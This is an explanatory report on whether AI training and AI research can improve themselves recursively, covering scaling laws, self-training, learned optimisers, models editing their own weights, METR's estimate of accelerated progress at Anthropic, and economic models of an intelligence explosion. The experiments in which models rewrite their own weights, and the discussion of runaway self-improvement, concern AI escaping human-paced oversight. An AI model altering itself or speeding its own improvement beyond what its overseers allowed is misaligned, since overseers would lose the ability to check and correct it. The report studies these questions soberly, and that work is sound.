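The standard formula for training language models is AdamW. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that AdamW treats a grid of weights as a collection of separate numbers and rescales the change to each one according to the size of its recent changes. The formula for adapting these steps stays fixed throughout training. A newer formula, Muon, trains models with billions of parameters about twice as efficiently, and the developer of the Kimi K2 models uses it. No network training under AdamW ever switches to Muon, however capable it becomes. People had to invent Muon and have to tune it. In fine-tuning experiments, it worked best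 with steps about a third as large as AdamW's, and results got much worse with larger steps.

The scaling law shows how little the improving weights speed up learning. Avoidable error is a × C^(−α), where C is training compute. If α is 0.05, which is near the low end of published estimates, ten times as much compute leaves

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

of the avoidable error, a reduction of about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. With the exponent of 0.154 that Liu used, halving it takes about 90 times the compute, which is far better but still a diminishing return.

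On a fixed set of chips, compute grows in proportion to time t, so the share of the remaining error that training removes per day is α / t. With α = 0.05, that is 0.5 percent a day on day 10 and 0.05 percent a day on day 100, even though the network is better by then.

A process that accelerated itself would behave very differently. If A is a measure of ability, and ability speeds up its own growth strongly enough, then

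dA/dt = m × A^2, which gives A = A₀ / (1 − m × A₀ × t).

With m × A₀ = 0.01 per day, ability doubles in 50 days, again in another 25, and again in another 12.5. The formula reaches infinity on day 100. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Genewein and colleagues say that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce it, but they expect some friction to slow the growth in any finite system long before it reached infinity.

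Ability can jump while prediction error falls slowly, as with GPT-4 on the bar exam. But passing an exam doesn't make a model learn faster, so jumps like this aren't evidence that training improves itself.

Some researchers use a looser definition that covers ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale on which "weak" recursive self-improvement means better performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, with returns that inevitably diminish. The "strong" kind also improves the ability to improve, and they know of no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. Cannell was right if he meant the weak kind, but Yudkowsky was never worried about that kind.

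### Learning from examples in the prompt

Training also produces a second way of learning, called in-context learning. If a user gives a language model a few words in an invented language with their translations, the model can often continue the pattern, although its weights don't change. Nobody programs this ability in. It develops because text is full of patterns that a reader can pick up partway through, and a network that picks them up predicts the rest of the text better.

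One theory is that the network has learned to run a learning algorithm of its own. Suppose a prompt contains two examples of an unknown rule, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A simple learner assumes that the answer is w times the input and starts from w = 0. It then takes one step of gradient descent, which means changing w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 0.2,

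w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. A transformer can reach the same answer without ever calculating w. Its attention operation, which combines information from different tokens, can weight each example's output by how well its input matches the new one:

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. They also trained small transformers on regression problems and found that the networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent.

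Full-sized language models probably do not work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected in 2023 that the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically on such problems. When they tested a model trained on ordinary text, showing it examples changed its answers differently from running gradient descent on the same examples.

In-context learning can also be surprisingly poor. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested 26 models of up to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits generated by small programs, and compared them with a simple method that counts how often each symbol has appeared so far. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, meaning it assigned the actual sequence a probability about 100 billion times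 lower. Cannell thinks of neural networks as efficient approximations to an ideal statistical learner, but none of these models came close to one on this unusual task, and the results give no sign that larger models did better.

Better in-context learning would matter for recursive self-improvement if it sped up the training that produces it, but it can't do so directly. What the network works out from a passage is lost when the passage ends, and AdamW then updates the weights by the same formula as before.

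A network can improve its own learning indirectly, because what it already knows can help it learn the next thing. Schmidhuber (2017), in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, notes that even a simple network learns new images faster after training on other images. He does not count this as true learning to learn, which requires the learning algorithm itself to be open to change. It fits the strict definition of self-improvement somewhat better, since an early gain does make a later one easier. But the scaling law comes from complete training runs, so it already includes any help of this kind, and the curve still flattens. The feedback is therefore too weak to offset the growing difficulty of each further gain.

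### How AlphaZero teaches itself

AlphaZero gets more feedback out of training because it makes its own training data. It learns a game such as Go in a loop:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these guesses to explore hundreds of possible continuations. Because it looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
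3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine the winner.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that its first choice comes closer to what the search preferred, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaZero is closer to recursive self-improvement than ordinary training is, because each gain helps produce the next. Better guesses make the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate. But the formula that changes the weights stays fixed, as in ordinary training, which is a good reason to deny that a program training against itself is recursive. Skill at Go does not help AlphaZero design a better learning algorithm. Improvement also slows as the network approaches perfect play, because the search has less to add.

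It may seem that a system can't learn anything new from data it made itself. A theorem called the data-processing inequality does say that no calculation can add information about the world that wasn't in its inputs. But as Zenil and colleagues point out, a learner with limited time may not have got at all the information it already has. Suppose one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a coin. Knowing which one is worth 10 bits. A learner who opens half the boxes has an even chance of finding the coin, and otherwise rules out half the possibilities, which is worth 1 bit. On average it has gained

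0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 bits,

although nothing in the boxes has changed. In the same way, the rules of Go already determine the best moves, and AlphaZero uses computation to find them.

### Language models trained on their own answers

Developers do something similar with language models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the learning algorithm makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a well-known mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, without human-written worked solutions.

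The method works only if checking an answer is more reliable than producing one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, every answer it trains on is correct. With a checker that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the correct share of the training data is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53 percent.

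If the model judges its own answers and can't tell good ones from bad, the share of correct answers stays at 20 percent and the model learns nothing from training about which answers are right. This is why self-training works best in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

The model also has to succeed sometimes. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B answered 76.3 percent of a set of mathematics problems correctly on average, and got at least one of four attempts right on 82.6 percent. A perfect checker could therefore pick out correct answers to some problems that the model usually fails. On the other 17.4 percent, all four attempts failed, so there was nothing to reward. More attempts would solve some of these problems, but each further solution would take more attempts. As training continues, the model gets the easier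 problems right nearly every time and learns little more from them, so improvement slows unless somebody supplies harder problems that the model can sometimes solve.

Without any check, the loop goes nowhere even in theory. Zenil and colleagues consider a new model R that trains only to predict the output of an old model Q. Its average error is

error = H(Q) + D(Q, R),

where H(Q) is the unavoidable randomness of the old model's output and D(Q, R) measures how far the two models differ. D is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best possible result of the training is therefore an exact copy of the old model.

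In practice the copy is usually worse, because it learns from a limited sample. Let diversity be the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation is simply a sample of N outputs from the last one, then on average

new diversity = (1 − 1/N) × old diversity.

With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations. Rare outputs disappear first and can't return. Neural networks don't train by simple resampling, so the formula doesn't predict how fast a real model would degrade. But researchers have seen a similar decline, called model collapse, in models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a tiny share of such text can cause it. Zenil and colleagues review other experiments, which found that developers can prevent model collapse by keeping the original data alongside the new.

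Zenil and colleagues' argument dates from January 2026, and the current version of their paper withdraws one part as too strong, the claim that outside data must always make up some minimum share of the training mix. The share can shrink toward zero if it shrinks slowly enough. If outside data makes up 1/2 of the first round, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, only a hundredth of the model's original distance from reality is left after 99 rounds. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of that distance remains no matter how many rounds follow.

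The outside influence doesn't have to be human text either. The rules of Go, a program that checks proofs, a measurement of how fast code runs and a failed experiment can all reveal a model's mistakes. AI systems could therefore improve for a long time with little human involvement, provided something other than the model determines what counts as success. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already help to create or select better training data for their successors.

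Improvement at tasks that have no fixed test is still unsolved. A scientist studying something unfamiliar, for example, has to decide what to measure and which experiments could distinguish two theories. An AI that did this would be improving its own test, and later rounds of training might reinforce any mistake it made there instead of correcting it.

### Learned optimisers

In all these loops, people still supply the formula that changes the weights. A learned optimiser replaces that formula with a small neural network, which calculates the change to each weight from the errors of the network being trained. The optimiser also has to be trained, normally with a handwritten formula such as Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. A sufficiently good optimiser might train its own replacement, which would be recursive in the strict sense.

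Researchers at Google tried this several times. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) found that a finished optimiser could train new ones from scratch, although nothing in its own training resembled that task. This worked for 10,000 steps, the length of the runs on which the optimiser had trained, but the new optimisers got worse when training continued beyond that.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the handwritten formula. They started with ten optimisers whose weights were random, and used some of them to train others. About every three hours, they compared two of the ten on 100 tasks, such as predicting text and classifying images. The better one replaced the worse, along with whichever optimiser had been training it. At first the optimisers learned very slowly or diverged, because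 none could yet train anything well. After several days they matched Adam with one fixed setting for all tasks. They then improved faster, because better optimisers were now doing the training, and eventually beat Adam even when the researchers tuned it separately for each task.

This is one of the clearest published cases of recursive self-improvement in neural networks, but it was far from automatic, because the researchers chose the tasks, designed the optimisers and ran the contest that removed the bad ones. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores and produced a good optimiser for the kinds of tasks it had been trained on.

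The approach was less successful at larger scale. *VeLO* (2022) describes an optimiser whose training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month. It could train other optimisers to a limited degree and sometimes did better than the usual methods, but the results tended to become unstable. The paper concludes that self-improving optimisers are "currently out of reach" because training an optimiser is too unlike the tasks on which VeLO had learned. In the 2021 experiment, the contest among ten candidates may have helped prevent this instability by repeatedly removing failures.

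Learned optimisers now take much less compute to train. *Celo2* (2026) presents one that needs only a few GPU hours of training and does better than VeLO on large tasks, including training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Far more researchers could therefore repeat the self-training experiment. But Celo2's update rule is fixed once its own training ends, and the language model it trains does not change that rule.

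### Models that edit their own weights

A language model could also influence its own learning by reasoning about it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own practice data and chooses settings such as the size of the training steps. An ordinary learning algorithm then changes the weights. The system, SEAL, discards those changes after each episode, so they don't build on one another.

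Two experiments published in November 2026 went further and had models change their weights without any learning algorithm. Zhang and Li gave Qwen3.8-27B access to its own weights and to its answers on 500 mathematics problems. The model could compare the activity inside one of its layers when it got problems wrong with the activity when it got them right. It could then write a program to weaken whatever distinguished the failures. If d is the direction of that difference and W the layer's grid of weights, the edit is

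new W = W − s × d × dᵀ × W,

and with s = 0.5 the layer's output along d falls by half.

In each generation, the model wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. The researchers scored all eight on 500 hidden problems, with four attempts per problem, and kept the best if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next set of edits.

| Generation | Gain on the hidden problems (percentage points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
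|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The gains seem to be shrinking rather than accelerating. The total gain of 2.5 points is about twice the first gain, as one would expect if each gain led to another half as large. The figures are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion, since a gain of two answers in 2,000 could easily be luck. Choosing the best of eight candidates on the same problems each time also favours lucky edits. On separate problems not used for selection, accuracy rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30 to 77.75 percent.

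The loop has the right structure for recursive self-improvement, because the edited model writes the next edit. But the gains alone don't show that editing made the model a better editor. Each generation could also look up what earlier ones had tried, and those records might have helped the original model just as much. A good test would be to let the original model write every edit and see whether it did worse.

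Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, got a larger gain from a single edit. Their 27-billion-parameter model, from the related Qwen3.5 family, improved by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, on 490 problems it had never seen. The original model sometimes got stuck and ran out of space before finishing its answer. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. This happened less often after the edit, which seems to explain much of the improvement, so the model may not know any more mathematics than before.

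Every session in this experiment started from the original weights. In five of the first eight sessions where the model could check its edit on reserved problems before submitting it, the model withdrew the edit. The other three sessions produced successively better versions of the model, but none was built on another. The improvement was therefore not recursive, although Fan and colleagues call it a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement.

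Their comparison of model sizes is more relevant to a possible explosion. Given the same task and tools, the model with 2 billion parameters made no edits, the one with 4 billion withdrew all of its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Only the largest model improved itself, and only it could repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced eight rows of weights with noise. The repaired copy solved 33 percent of the text problems, up from none, and regained 83 percent of the original accuracy on image tasks.

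Self-improvement can sustain itself only if more capable models are better at editing themselves and the edits make them generally more capable. The first condition may hold, since a 9-billion-parameter model wrecked itself while a 27-billion-parameter model could improve itself. But so far the edits have done little to make models generally more capable. There is no sign yet that gaining a few points on mathematics problems improves a model's ability to edit itself as much as the increase in parameters did.

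### What the brain does better

Cannell added that the brain is still better than artificial networks at automatic self-improvement. The most obvious difference is that people keep learning. A person who solves a problem at work remembers the solution the next day, while the work most language models do after training doesn't change their weights.

People also learn how to learn. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* contrasts game-playing AI, which needed thousands of hours of practice, with people, who can grasp the basics of a new video game within minutes. It describes a theory that the brain learns about particular examples in the short term and, over longer periods, learns abstract skills and rules that apply to many tasks. Both kinds of learning can last, unlike what a language model learns from its prompt.

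None of this requires the brain to rewrite its learning algorithm. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell lists the learning and reward machinery among the few things that are innate. His evidence is that one general algorithm can learn very different things. For example, when researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the brain area that normally handles sound, it developed the features of a visual area, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as usual. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes also divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that supplies its goals and rewards. If both are right, the brain is a strong example of learning under a largely fixed rule.

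The forum essay *AI self-improvement is possible* argues that children use some of their time to build mental systems that then manage their later learning. This is its explanation for why human children take longer than other animals to learn simple actions such as walking, but end up far more capable. The essay rejects two more ordinary explanations. If human brains had many more layers for simple actions, people should react more slowly than animals of similar size, and they don't. If human brains were simply built to learn slowly and reach a higher level, the cleverest adults should have been slow as children, but they tended to be ahead.

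Its everyday examples are more convincing. People can decide that a bad experience was a rare accident and learn less from it. Someone learning a new game may improve quickly after a friend suggests playing it like a familiar one. In both cases, what the person already knows changes how they learn.

The argument from childhood is weaker because it reaches its conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and it considers only a few. One commenter pointed out that a baby with a more developed brain would need about three more months in the womb and would have a head too large for a safe birth. Human infants may therefore be slow partly because they are born early.

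The essay also estimates that an AI could go through the equivalent of this development in five minutes to a day if all the work could run in parallel. This is hard to reconcile with the lifetime estimate. Performing 10^25 FLOP in a day takes about 116,000 of Cannell's high-end GPUs at full speed, which a developer might have, but doing it in five minutes takes more than 30 million, which is more than anyone has.

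Experience would be another bottleneck. Cannell estimates that GPT-4 went through more than 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, roughly 10,000 times as fast as a person could. That was possible because the text already existed. An AI that learns from its own work has to do the work first, which may mean waiting for experiments or other people.

Continual learning would still make the feedback stronger than it is in today's models. An AI that found a better way to study could keep using it, choose its own practice problems and build on the results for years. People already do all this, and they don't become superintelligent. The essay attributes this argument to Hanson but doesn't treat it as decisive, because returns to intelligence don't seem to diminish around the human level. An AI could also do the equivalent of adding neurons or copying a finished mind, which a person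 can't do. Human experience is therefore good evidence that lifelong learning levels off in a brain of fixed size, but not that it would level off at the same point in a machine that can grow.

### What this means for sudden gains

Cannell's remark is accurate in the senses that matter least for an intelligence explosion.

| Possible meaning | Does it happen automatically? | Is it recursive? | Room for a sudden gain |
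|---|---|---|---|
| Training improves the weights | Yes | No | Little beyond what the scaling law predicts |
| Training teaches the network to learn | Yes | Weakly | Little while the learning disappears with the prompt; more with continual learning |
| The network makes its own training data | Only in loops that people set up | Partly, if something outside the model checks the results | Large and fast in skills that a program can check |
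| The network changes its learning rule | No | Yes, in the 2021 experiment with optimisers; unproven for language models | Potentially the largest, but small so far |

The first two support his view that a training run won't suddenly take off. They are not evidence about what an AI could achieve by deliberately inventing a better learning algorithm, which he rules out on separate grounds.

Near-term surprises are most likely to come from self-generated data. AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play in about a day, and R1-Zero's score more than quadrupled without a new pre-training run. Both systems learned skills with clear right answers. Some AI research has clear answers too, since a program can measure whether a new training method reaches a lower prediction error with the same compute. A developer could reward a model for finding better methods, much as DeepSeek rewarded correct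 answers in mathematics. This would train the model in the skill needed for deliberate redesign, although each attempt would require a training experiment rather than a quick check of an answer.

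## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies already use their models to look for better training methods. A model writes code for its successor, tests possible changes by training small networks, and identifies those that lower prediction error. The company uses these changes in its next training run, and the resulting model takes over the research. This process involves a whole company rather than a single network, so it more closely resembles Good's machines, which design their successors, than Yudkowsky's seed AI.

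It also differs from learning. During training, a formula such as AdamW adjusts the weights millions of times without anyone making a decision. The research loop can replace that formula, along with the architecture, the data and the tests, but each round requires a series of decisions:

1. Someone picks a problem, such as why a network learns slowly from long documents.
2. A person or a model proposes a change and writes the code for it.
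3. The model trains small networks with and without the change and compares them.
4. The team decides whether to believe the result and whether the change is likely to help at full scale.
5. Engineers combine the surviving changes with new data and train the next model.

The loop is strictly recursive if each new model does this work better than the last. Early gains were small. Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite the example of AlphaEvolve in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Discoveries by this Google DeepMind agent cut the time needed to train language models by 1 percent, which does very little to help the next agent find further savings.

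### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share depends heavily on which code one counts. An earlier analysis, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimated it at around 50 percent of the lines added, but closer to 90 percent if one included every useful script, even those run only once.

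In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The poll was much larger than the 16-person survey METR had criticised earlier in the year, but its respondents may have been just as bad at judging their own speed.

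Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned an engineer to this for that long, so it would be misleading to say that Claude saved four years of work.

Tests of research skill are more relevant to the loop than code totals. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The test gives Claude a fixed goal and an exact measure of success, and self-training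 also works best under these conditions.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from zero, for doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, to 100 percent, for doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

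In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure automation across all its model development, as part of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 types. Claude analyzed how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

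By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise is striking, but Claude rated its own contribution, and a share of tasks is weak evidence about speed.

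The tasks that people keep can hold everything else back. Suppose people do 10 percent of a project at their old speed and AI does the rest ten times as fast. The project then takes

0.1 + 0.9 / 10 = 0.19

of the original time, so it finishes about five times sooner. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would finish only ten times sooner. Anthropic expects such a bottleneck in code review if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

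### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic's staff still choose the important problems, decide whether to believe a result, and recognise when to abandon an approach. The company tested whether Claude could take over some of this work, using 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the idea from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

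Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. The improvement between models is more informative than either score.

Research judgment is hard to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic tried to select pairs where researchers agreed on which proposal was better, but it estimated that human researchers would still match the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time. Picking the better of two proposals, or the next step in a session, is also easier than deciding which problem a company should spend the next year on.

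### METR's measurement of the speed-up

Better research tools matter for an intelligence explosion only if they lead to better models sooner. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

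METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of the case relies mostly on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability scale:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
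| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scale may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

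Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. The size of the speed-up also surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

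METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Reasoning models are one rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. But OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so much of the effect of reasoning models is already in METR's baseline. They can't easily explain why progress since October 2025 was twice as fast again.

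The assessment has a serious weakness, which METR states at the top. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 percent figure. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers can partly check the statistics on test scores, but they have to take METR's word on what caused the speed-up.

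The speed-up came mainly from AI helping people. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and such a speed-up now seems to have happened.

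### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through larger training runs and better methods, and AI researchers affect only the methods. Suppose each source had provided half of the earlier growth, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. If total growth doubles to 2 and compute still provides 0.5, methods have to provide 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had provided three fifths of the earlier growth, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is two to three times.

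Finding better methods also takes both researchers and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers would also use up the easiest ideas faster, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is close to her estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence.

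Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which is different from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. By the same formula, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have doubled the speed of progress in methods but made overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

Her calculation assumes that AI did all the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computers too. He uses a similar formula with slightly different weights, taken from Greenblatt:

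progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI gives 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can use far more compute for experiments without making its final training runs larger. If AI was the reason Anthropic devoted more chips to research, then AI arguably still caused the speed-up. But whether the speed-up came from more chips or better software matters a lot for Cannell's argument, because a sudden leap on existing hardware would have to come from software alone.

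Anthropic has promised to treat "dramatically accelerated progress" as a warning sign. Its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already had. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

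### When the loop accelerates

A company can double its pace once without starting an explosion. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how quickly better software makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

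Suppose AI does all the research, its number of chips is fixed, and experiments need no compute of their own. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time to the next doubling then changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

The top of the fraction is how much the required research grows from one doubling to the next, and the bottom is how much the research workforce grows. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take:

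| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| r = 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Real software would hit some limit first, but it could improve enormously before then. With r = 0.5, the fifth doubling alone takes eight years. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing because the research gets harder faster than the AI systems doing it improve.

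Nobody has measured r well for AI research. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was imperfect and varied across fields.

METR's result doesn't settle the question, because progress can speed up temporarily whatever the value of r. If a developer's researchers suddenly became ten times as productive and then improved no further, effective research effort would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, assuming labour and experimental compute matter equally. With r = 1, software would eventually be about 3.2 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which is about one extra year of progress at the threefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates for pretraining. Progress would then return to its old rate.

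The gain in labour has to keep growing to sustain the faster rate, so Cotra thinks it must already be larger than her initial estimate. She expects it to keep growing because better models will speed researchers up even more. She writes that this compounding, extrapolated naively, leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that one change of pace, at one company over about twelve months, will continue.

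### Whether labour can replace experiments

The table of doublings assumes that a million AI researchers can make progress as easily as a thousand, even if they share the same computers for experiments. Cannell could object that a new method is no use until someone has tested it. If so, a sudden increase in AI labour would leave most of the new researchers waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

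Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Giving compute and labour equal weight, the formula used by Whitfill and Wu becomes

research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into Cotra's square root. The following table shows what happens if compute stays the same and labour increases a hundredfold:

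| Elasticity σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double research effort.

This changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is 1 and the two inputs matter equally, r has to exceed 2, because doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 1.4. In the example with r = 2, each doubling of efficiency would therefore take six months instead of less time than the last. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it's implausible that improvements get easier to find, because human researchers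 alone could then have set off an explosion.

The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If a company responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably good substitutes. The data include 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

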